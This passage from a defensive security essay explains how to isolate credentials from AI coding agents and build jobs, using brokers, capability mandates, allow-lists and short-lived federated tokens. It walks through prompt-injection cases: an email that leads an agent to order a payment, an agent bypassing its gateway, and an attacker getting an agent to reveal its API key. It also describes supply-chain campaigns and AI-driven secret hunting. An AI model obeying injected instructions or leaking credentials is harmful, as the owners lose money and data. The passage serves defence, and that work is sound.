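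A person first signs a "mandate" with their own passkey. It lists the services and actions open to the agent, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. When the agent wants to use a service, the login works as follows:

1. The service sends a random challenge.
2. The program that runs the agent reports the service's address from the live connection, so the model cannot substitute another.
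3. The authenticator checks the address and the action against the mandate. If the action needs approval, the person sees a summary on their own device and signs it.
4. The chip signs the challenge together with the address and the action.
5. The service checks the signatures and issues a short-lived token tied to the chip's key.

The last step uses an existing standard called DPoP, which requires the client to prove that it holds the matching private key whenever it uses the token. A thief who has only the token can't use it. An agent can also pass part of its task to another agent with a narrower mandate, but never a broader one.

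The security analysis is informal, and Ganesan has not built a full version, so there are no measurements of its speed, reliability or ease of use. Services would also have to accept these signatures. For those that don't, the authenticator would obtain ordinary tokens and keep them from the model, much as other brokers do.

The proposal rates the s1ngularity attack as "blocked" because the malware would have found no credentials on disk. This is true only of credentials the developer has moved into the authenticator. Malware on the same machine could also request a signature from the authenticator, so the outcome depends on whether the authenticator can identify the requester.

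### Where the broker runs and how it identifies its clients

A broker that runs under the agent's own user account protects very little. A hijacked agent could read the file from which the broker loads its secrets, loosen the broker's policy, or replace the broker's program before it next starts. Blocking other processes from reading the broker's memory, as factotum does, prevents none of these attacks.

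The agent must also be unable to bypass the broker. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested an external gateway with two agent programs whose built-in tools were still switched on. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. An agent can also bypass the broker if it can read a second copy of the key in a configuration file.

Running the broker under a separate account protects the broker's files and memory from the agent as long as the kernel works correctly. Kodathala puts the gateway on another machine, so an attacker who becomes root on the agent's machine can send requests in the agent's name but can't read the keys. Plan 9 users could get a similar benefit by running factotum on their own terminal and using it from a shared server.

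On a single machine, the broker can query the kernel for the process and account at the other end of a Unix socket, and the client can't falsify the result. This reliably separates the agent from the build, but it doesn't separate the agent's main program from a malicious test the agent has started, because both run under the same account.

Ganesan suggests also checking a process's ancestry, so that the authenticator signs only for processes it launched and their descendants. This would exclude malware that a developer starts in another terminal, but not a malicious package that the agent installs, because the package's script runs as a descendant of the agent. Ganesan acknowledges that the check is weak on some systems and that an administrator can defeat it.

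When sandboxes can see each other's sockets, the broker also needs a way to tell which sandbox is making a request. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives each sandbox a random token to present, so one agent cannot use another's access. Tracekit Box gives each microVM its own channel to the host, which is simpler because the channel identifies the client.

### Hardy's confused deputy

Identifying the agent still doesn't reveal whose wishes it is carrying out. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the same problem in a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

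The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. It acted with two sets of rights, its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which to use. Hardy's solution was a capability, which identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not get the compiler to write there.

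CapSeal's handles are similar, since each identifies an action and authorises it. They prevent the agent from using the broker for actions that nobody granted. But an attacker who hijacks the agent need only persuade it to use a handle it already has. Hardy's compiler would always use the statistics capability for statistics because it was programmed to, whereas a language model reads the developer's instructions and a stranger's text together and may follow either.

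*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user's task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, since it can verify who called it but cannot detect that text in an email caused the call.

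Better identity checks don't stop an agent from following instructions hidden in a document its owner asked it to read, because the agent is then acting with the owner's rights. In Kodathala's system, for example, the user signs every message, and the agent's actions must refer to the latest one. This stops a stranger from posing as the owner in a shared chat, but the hidden instructions would still work.

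### Limits on what the agent can request

If a broker can't tell whether a request is legitimate, its operator can still restrict which requests are possible. These restrictions help most when they also cover the values in a request. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined three widely used agent toolkits: LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. By default, they limited which tools an agent could use but did not check whether the values it supplied were authorised. A check of form alone would allow an instruction to send a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, because the instruction is correctly formed.

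Mellafe Zuvic's control, ScopeGate, compares such values with a list written by the operator. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised requests from an attacking model that could see why earlier ones had failed. The list has to come from somewhere the model can't influence, because otherwise an injected instruction could get the agent to add an account to it.

Lists of permitted values also block some legitimate work. Kodathala tested a list of known payees on simulated banking tasks with two models. The list blocked all seven harmful actions the models attempted, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% because one task required paying someone who wasn't on the list. No attack had fully succeeded without the list either, so this small test showed the list's drawback more clearly than its benefit. Kodathala also notes that several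 permitted actions can add up to a harmful one.

Fixed destinations keep the credential from reaching an attacker's server, but they don't control what the agent sends to a permitted server. *Tracekit Box* states this limit and gives the example of a service that downloads Go libraries on request and could relay private data to other hosts. The Copilot attacker used GitHub in much the same way.

Human approval can catch a request that fits all the rules but makes no sense, as long as the person can see what they are approving. Miller wrote that users seldom turned on ssh-agent's confirmation prompts and that attackers could trick users fairly easily because the prompt did not name the destination. An attacker who knew when the user normally logged in could make a request at that moment. Ganesan's design shows the exact action, and the resulting signature covers only that action. This is much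 better, but it doesn't help someone who has stopped reading the prompts. Tracekit Box holds connections to unlisted hosts for approval and allows up to 30 such requests a minute, far more than anyone could consider properly. Approval is best kept for rare and serious actions, such as publishing a release.

Spending limits are easier to enforce because they don't require anyone to judge the agent's purpose, but the check can still be written incorrectly. An early version of ScopeGate rejected any amount greater than the ceiling. It let through NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", because a computer never treats NaN as greater than anything. The corrected version accepts only a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

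A spending limit on each request doesn't limit the total. If the broker allows *r* requests an hour, each costing at most *c*, and nobody notices for *t* hours, the loss can reach *r × c × t*. At 60 requests an hour and 50 cents each, that is $300 over a ten-hour night. A fixed daily budget is safer, provided the broker stops when the budget runs out and doesn't just send a warning. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a system that keeps secrets out of the agent's container, but lists hard spending caps among the system's unfinished features.

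### A broker on the example host

The developer could add an account called **broker** to hold the model API key and the push token. The broker would listen on a socket that the agent account can use but the build and test accounts cannot, and only root could change its program or rules. The developer should replace both credentials during the move, because old copies may remain in the agent's transcripts.

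For the model API key, the broker would accept only model requests, send them only to the provider and enforce a daily budget. For the push token, the agent would run Git itself, and the broker would add the token to Git's web requests for the project's repository. This avoids the attack through repository settings because the broker never runs Git on files the agent wrote. A simple proxy like this can't detect which branch a push will change, so the repository's host still has to restrict the token to the agent's branches.

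Some programs can connect to a network port but not to a socket file. If the broker opens a port for them, a malicious build job could also connect to it and use the agent's model account. To prevent this, the administrator would need a firewall rule that lets only the agent's user ID connect to the port.

The broker also makes it practical for the firewall to block all of the agent's traffic to other machines, because the agent's main program no longer has to contact the model provider or the repository's host directly. Package downloads would need a separate route, such as the second commands account.

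The table shows what an attacker who controls agent could do before and after these changes. It assumes that the repository's host already restricts the push token.

| Attacker's aim | Keys in the agent account | Keys in the broker account |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the keys and use them from another machine | Possible | Blocked |
| Run up the model bill | Possible until someone revokes the key | Possible up to the daily budget |
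| Send private files straight to the attacker's server | Possible | Blocked by the firewall |
| Publish private files in a branch, if the repository is public | Possible | Possible |
| Push harmful code to the agent's branches | Possible | Possible |
| Use the keys after dev stops every process in agent | Possible | Blocked until the agent runs again |

A hijacked agent can no longer read any of the six credentials, but it can still use two of them. The broker protects the model API key more than the push token. A stolen API key is valuable to anyone who wants free use of the model, whereas an attacker would want the push token mainly to change the project's code, which the hijacked agent can still do.

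The broker also has to be correct, so, like OpenSSH's monitor, it should be a small program that accepts few kinds of request.

An attacker who uses a kernel flaw to become root could read both keys from the broker's memory. To prevent this, the developer could run the broker on a small separate machine that runs no agents or builds. The broker could then no longer rely on the kernel to identify the agent's account, so the agent's machine would need a credential, such as a key, to connect. An attacker with root on the agent's machine could copy that key too, so the broker should accept it only from that machine's address and keep the same limits on branches and spending.

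## Disposable build machines and short-lived tokens

A broker keeps a long-lived key away from the agent, but anyone who breaks into the broker still gets a key that may work for years. For some tasks, a project can avoid storing a key. The build service starts a new machine for each job and gives the job proof of its identity. The job exchanges that proof for a credential that soon expires, and the service destroys the machine after the job. On the example host, this design could replace the build account's two credentials, the publishing token and the deployment role.

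### From a job to a temporary credential

On GitHub Actions, a deployment to the cloud would go through these steps:

1. GitHub, or a program that the project runs itself, starts a machine from a clean disk image. The runner on it accepts one job.
2. The job requests a signed statement of its identity from GitHub. According to Stéphane Robert, who has written guides to the method, the statement gives the repository, the branch or tag, the workflow, the job and the environment. An environment here means a deployment target, such as "production", for which the project can set its own rules.
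3. The job sends the statement to the cloud provider.
4. The provider checks GitHub's signature and compares the statement with a trust rule that the project has written.
5. If they match, the provider returns credentials that work for between 15 minutes and an hour.
6. The job deploys the software, and GitHub destroys the machine.

The exchange in the middle is called workload identity federation, because the cloud provider relies on another organisation to identify a program, or workload. Neither side has to store a password for the other. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, explains that AWS downloads GitHub's public signing keys from a fixed web address.

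The trust rule checks two parts of the statement. The "audience" is the service the statement is meant for, and checking it prevents someone from using the statement with a different service. The "subject" identifies the repository and usually the branch or environment. GitHub signs statements for all its customers with the same keys, so a rule that didn't check the subject could admit another customer's job. Datadog's sample rule specifies one repository and ends in a wildcard, so it admits every job in that repository, from any branch. That is a poor choice if an agent can push branches to the repository.

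Using a fresh machine for each job prevents the problem at PyTorch, where a program left behind by one job waited for the next. The disk has to be new as well as the runner. GitHub's runner can stop after a single job, but that doesn't clean the machine, so anything the job left on the disk would still be available to the next runner that used it. A project that hosts its own runners could run each job in a new microVM or a newly rented virtual machine.

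A fresh machine doesn't protect a job from code inside that job. If a job is allowed to request an identity statement, every step in it can do so, including a third-party action or a library's installation script. The tj-actions attack worked on new machines for much the same reason. This is another reason to keep tests and builds out of the job that deploys or publishes.

Caches can also carry an attack from one fresh machine to the next, as they did at Cline. Adnan Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes an attack chain he reported to Google in December 2025. He started with harmless-looking code execution in a minor repository belonging to Angular, a web development framework, and used cache poisoning to show that an attacker could have compromised the main repository. Google fixed the problem.

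### Publishing packages without a stored token

Trusted publishing applies the same exchange to package registries. PyPI introduced it in 2023 and npm in 2025. On PyPI, a maintainer registers the repository and the workflow file that may publish a package. The publishing job presents its identity statement, and PyPI returns a token that works for 15 minutes.

PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) describes attackers who altered workflows in many repositories to send stored publishing tokens to their own servers. They obtained some tokens but do not appear to have used them on PyPI, which invalidated the tokens and contacted the maintainers. A project that used trusted publishing and had deleted its old token would have had no stored publishing token for them to steal.

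An attacker who can change a workflow may still be able to run it and get a new token. PyPI's registration covers the name of the workflow file but not the branch, so an altered copy of that file on another branch could match the registration. To prevent this, the maintainer can also register an environment and configure it on GitHub to accept only the main branch.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to change the workflow. The security company Trend Micro describes an attack on the Python package elementary-data in which someone injected commands into a GitHub Actions script and triggered the project's own release process. As with the keyv packages, the project's legitimate build system then signed and published the malicious version, which trusted publishing does not prevent.

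### The SLSA Level 3 rule

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of security requirements for build systems. It deals mainly with provenance, meaning a record of the source code and build process that produced a package. Build Level 1 requires such a record. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 adds two rules:

- The build steps that a project defines must not be able to reach the secret that signs the record.
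- One build must not be able to influence another, either by leaving something on the machine or by putting false entries in a shared cache.

The first rule resembles OpenSSH's separation between the child and the monitor. A malicious library can corrupt the package it helps to build, but it can't forge a record that attributes the package to a different source. The build account on the example host would break this rule if it held a signing key, because the runner and all the build steps share that account.

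Level 3 covers the build service's signing secret but not the project's own credentials, so a project can meet it and still expose its publishing token to a test. GitHub rates its signed build records at Level 2 by default. A project can reach Level 3 by moving the build into a reusable workflow, which isolates the build from the workflow that calls it.

### What a shorter lifetime saves

The blast radius of a stolen credential is roughly the harm it allows per hour multiplied by the number of hours until it expires or someone revokes it.

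METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that in March one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud machine that also held an API key for publicly available models. A login page was supposed to protect the machine, but a flaw in the AI-written app silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the site, asked an agent for its API key, and got it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

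Three weeks is 504 hours, so the attacker used about $1,200 of credits an hour on average. The table shows the loss at that rate for different lifetimes.

| How long the stolen key works | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $300 |
| 1 hour | $1,200 |
| 1 day | $29,000 |
| 3 weeks | $600,000 |

METR did not notice the theft sooner because its evaluations normally use a lot of model time and produce many odd errors, the credits were free, and it could not set a spending limit on that kind of key. An organisation that checks its bill more often would probably have caught the theft earlier, but an expiry time limits how long a stolen key works even if nobody notices the theft.

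Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that someone misused a key belonging to three developers in Mexico for 48 hours, running up charges of about $1,700 an hour. The hourly rate could be higher in other cases. A thief who knows that a token expires in an hour also has a reason to spend faster, so a short lifetime works best with a budget.

A bigger problem with the estimate is that a one-hour token caps the loss near $1,200 only if the attacker can't come back for the next one. The METR attacker added an SSH key to the machine, which gave continued access. If the machine had fetched a new token every hour, the attacker could have taken each one, and the loss might have been much the same.

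Destroying the machine when the job ends limits how long an attacker can keep renewing tokens. If a job can run for at most *J* hours and each token lasts *L* hours, an attacker inside the job can request new tokens until the job ends, then use the last one until it expires, so *T* is at most *J + L*. GitHub's default job limit is six hours, so with one-hour tokens *T* is at most seven hours, or about $8,300 at METR's rate. Limiting the job to 10 minutes and the token to 15 reduces this to 25 minutes, or about $500.

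These limits suit builds better than agents. A release job takes only a few minutes, but an agent may work on a task all day, and its machine has to last as long as the task does. Besides shortening the life of its credentials, METR began reviewing apps before researchers put them online, added spending alerts where it could, and monitored keys for unusual use.

### When an attack takes five minutes

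The formula works well for spending, which grows steadily with time, but badly for data theft, which an attacker may need to do only once.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers whose AI agents searched GitHub for the secrets that applications use to sign in. In one case, an agent found such a secret in public code and signed in to a company's Azure cloud as the application. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) reports that the agent began taking data from Azure Key Vault, which stores other credentials, five minutes after the search started. When some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface, the agent corrected the mistake in about 28 seconds without human help.

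Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* points out that this is a single case, not a typical time. But Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data* reports another Microsoft investigation, published on December 1, in which attackers queried an internet provider's customer records only seven minutes after the first activity that Microsoft detected. Microsoft concluded that an AI tool had assisted parts of the operation, but not that it had run the whole attack alone.

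Even a 15-minute token would have outlasted either attack, and a one-hour token would have outlasted it many times over. A security team also can't count on revoking a credential in time, since five minutes may pass before anyone reads the alert. These attackers tend to be noisy, which makes them easier to detect. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) notes that one widely used AI attack tool does not hide its bursts of requests by default. But detection at minute six would still have been too late.

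To defend against an attack this fast, the developer has to reduce *A*. A deployment credential that can update one service but can't read the company's store of secrets is of little use to someone looking for data, however long it remains valid.

Federation would have helped in the Azure case for a different reason, because the application would have had no long-lived secret for someone to leave in public code. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets and supplied the material for the first Help Net Security article, retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. More than 64% still worked in January 2026. Deleting a secret from the code doesn't help much, since Git keeps the old version. GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a test repository and had an AI agent examine it. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including a key that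 the next commit had removed.

The main benefit of short-lived credentials may be that old copies stop working, as most of the tokens in the tj-actions logs soon did.

### Trust rules that outlast the tokens

The wfx-loot campaign, which began on November 10, 2026, exposed a weakness in the exchange. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* reports that attackers used stolen GitHub credentials from 4,837 accounts to open test pull requests in 61,764 repositories, which showed them where they could write. They then added a script of about 1,500 lines to the projects' automated jobs. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that at least 1,835 repositories ran the script and lost credentials. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* later put the number at about 1,970. Both counts probably miss attacks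 in private repositories.

The script collected stored secrets and could also get new credentials through federation. TecnoAndroid's *GitHub, 4.837 account violati per rubare segreti e chiavi cloud* reports that the script could exchange a job's identity statement for temporary credentials on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. To the cloud provider, this was a valid request from the right repository. On AWS, the script could then switch to other roles mentioned in the repository and create long-lived keys.

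The script also changed who could get in later. On AWS, it rewrote a role's trust rule to accept any AWS account. On Azure, it registered new federated credentials for the victim's applications, which let workflows in the compromised repository sign in again. Neither change depended on a token, so the attacker could still have access after the victim replaced every token. Help Net Security advises finding and removing each change in every cloud account that the affected workflows could reach. The search is harder because the attackers often reverted their code and deleted the logs within a minute.

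If *A* in the formula includes creating new access, *T* becomes the lifetime of whatever the attacker creates, which may have no end, rather than the lifetime of the stolen token. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, argues that two permissions determine how much damage an attacker can do with an automated identity: permission to add a credential to it and permission to change what it trusts. Many teams instead concentrate on replacing the identity's secret regularly. After wfx-loot, the WorkOS argument looks correct, at least for identities with broad rights in a cloud account.

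A loose subject rule can let a workflow on an unreviewed branch obtain a cloud role. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) describes how attackers planted more than 13,500 branches through over 850 compromised accounts. Pushing a branch started a workflow that printed the repository's secrets. Since July, GitHub had held suspicious runs in public repositories until a collaborator approved them, but the hold didn't cover private repositories. Cloud logs showed that the victims' own workflows also ran on the planted branches and obtained AWS roles, so the trust rules for those roles must have accepted unreviewed branches.

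Some projects also check network addresses. Elastic's *AWS Credentials Used from GitHub Actions and Non-CI/CD Infrastructure* recommends that a role's trust rule accept identity statements only from the addresses of GitHub's runners. This stops a thief who copies a statement and presents it from another network, but it wouldn't have stopped wfx-loot from making the exchange inside a job on one of those runners. Elastic also provides a search that flags AWS keys used both from GitHub Actions and from an unrelated network, a good sign that someone has copied a key out of a job.

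### Moving the example host's releases

The developer would leave the agent where it is and move tests, package building and releases to single-use machines. GitHub's hosted machines are the simplest choice because GitHub creates and destroys them. The developer could then remove the build, test and package accounts from the example host.

For deployment, the developer would first detach the existing role from the host, so that the metadata service has no credentials to give out. A new role would accept only jobs from the project's repository that use an environment called "release". When the subject of a GitHub statement identifies an environment, it normally omits the branch, so the developer has to restrict the environment to the main branch in GitHub's settings. The environment should also require dev's approval. The role needs permission only to update the deployed service, and must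 not be able to create keys, edit roles or read stored secrets. Its sessions can last 15 minutes.

For packages, the developer would register the same repository and environment with the registry, then revoke the old publishing token. PyPI accepts jobs from a project's own runners as well as GitHub's. npm's version worked only with hosted runners when it was introduced, so a developer who publishes there should check whether that has changed before setting up their own runners.

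The subject rule matters a great deal because of the agent's push token. If the rule has a wildcard like the one in Datadog's example, a hijacked agent could push a branch that makes a workflow request the deployment role, without needing access to the build account. Denying the push token permission to edit workflow files wouldn't prevent this if an existing workflow runs a script that the agent can change, as at PyTorch.

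The table compares single-use machines and narrow trust rules with the best arrangement on the host so far, which uses separate accounts for tests and packaging.

| What the attacker controls | Release credentials on the host | Single-use machines |
|---|---|---|
| A test | Neither credential, unless a kernel flaw gives the test root | Neither, even with root on the test machine |
| The whole example host | Both | Neither, unless dev's cloud profile can edit the trust rule |
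| The job that publishes and deploys | Both, with a publishing token that works until someone revokes it | Both, for the length of the job plus 15 minutes |
| dev's GitHub account | Possibly both, by starting an altered release | Possibly both, if the attacker can also approve the release |

The biggest improvement is in the second row. A kernel flaw like Copy Fail would still expose the four credentials that remain on or near the host, but the attacker could no longer use them to publish packages unless the developer's cloud profile has administrator rights, as many do. An attacker who reads such a profile can do by hand what the wfx-loot script did. The developer should use a separate administrator login for changing roles and keep it off this machine.

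The fourth row shows the risk of relying on GitHub's assertions. An attacker who steals a GitHub token with enough rights can start a release and may also be able to approve it, since GitHub accepts approvals through its API. The wfx-loot script also forged the passing test results that some projects require before a merge. The developer should therefore approve releases in a browser on another device and keep any GitHub token that can approve them off the host.

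The agent's two keys don't change. The broker still needs a model API key, because not every provider accepts a job's identity in exchange for a short-lived token. A developer who accesses models through a cloud provider can often use that provider's temporary credentials instead, and the broker could renew them every hour. An attacker who copied a credential from the broker would have at most an hour to use it elsewhere.

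### Speed, money and upkeep

A new machine has to start and download the project's libraries before each job. If this takes four minutes and the project runs 40 ten-minute jobs a day, it adds 160 minutes of machine time a day. The wait is a bigger problem for an agent that repeatedly runs the tests and corrects its code, because ten rounds would add 40 minutes. A shared cache would save much of that time but could again expose the project to the kind of attack used on Angular. The better compromise is to let the agent run quick tests on the host, in an account without credentials, and use fresh machines for the tests that decide whether dev merges the code.

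Disposable machines would cost little for a project of this size. The 40 jobs would use a little over nine hours of machine time a day. At ten cents an hour, that comes to about 93 cents a day, or $28 a month. A permanent second machine at the same rate would cost $2.40 a day. Hosted runners may cost more per minute, although GitHub has long offered its standard ones free to public projects. A company with thousands of long builds a day would pay much more.

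Upkeep is likely to be the largest drawback. If the developer runs single-use machines without GitHub's help, a program has to create them, and it needs a long-lived credential to create machines and register runners. That program must not run on the example host, where an attacker who became root could take the credential. Somebody also has to keep the disk image current, since every new machine inherits any flaws in the image.

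The developer should also regularly compare the trust rules with a saved copy, list the credentials attached to each cloud identity, and search the cloud's logs for roles obtained by jobs running from unexpected branches. A renamed repository or workflow may no longer match its rule, which can block a release until someone corrects the rule. A GitHub outage can also block a release, even when the project urgently needs to publish a security fix. Keeping the old publishing token as a spare would solve that problem, but the token would work until someone revoked it.
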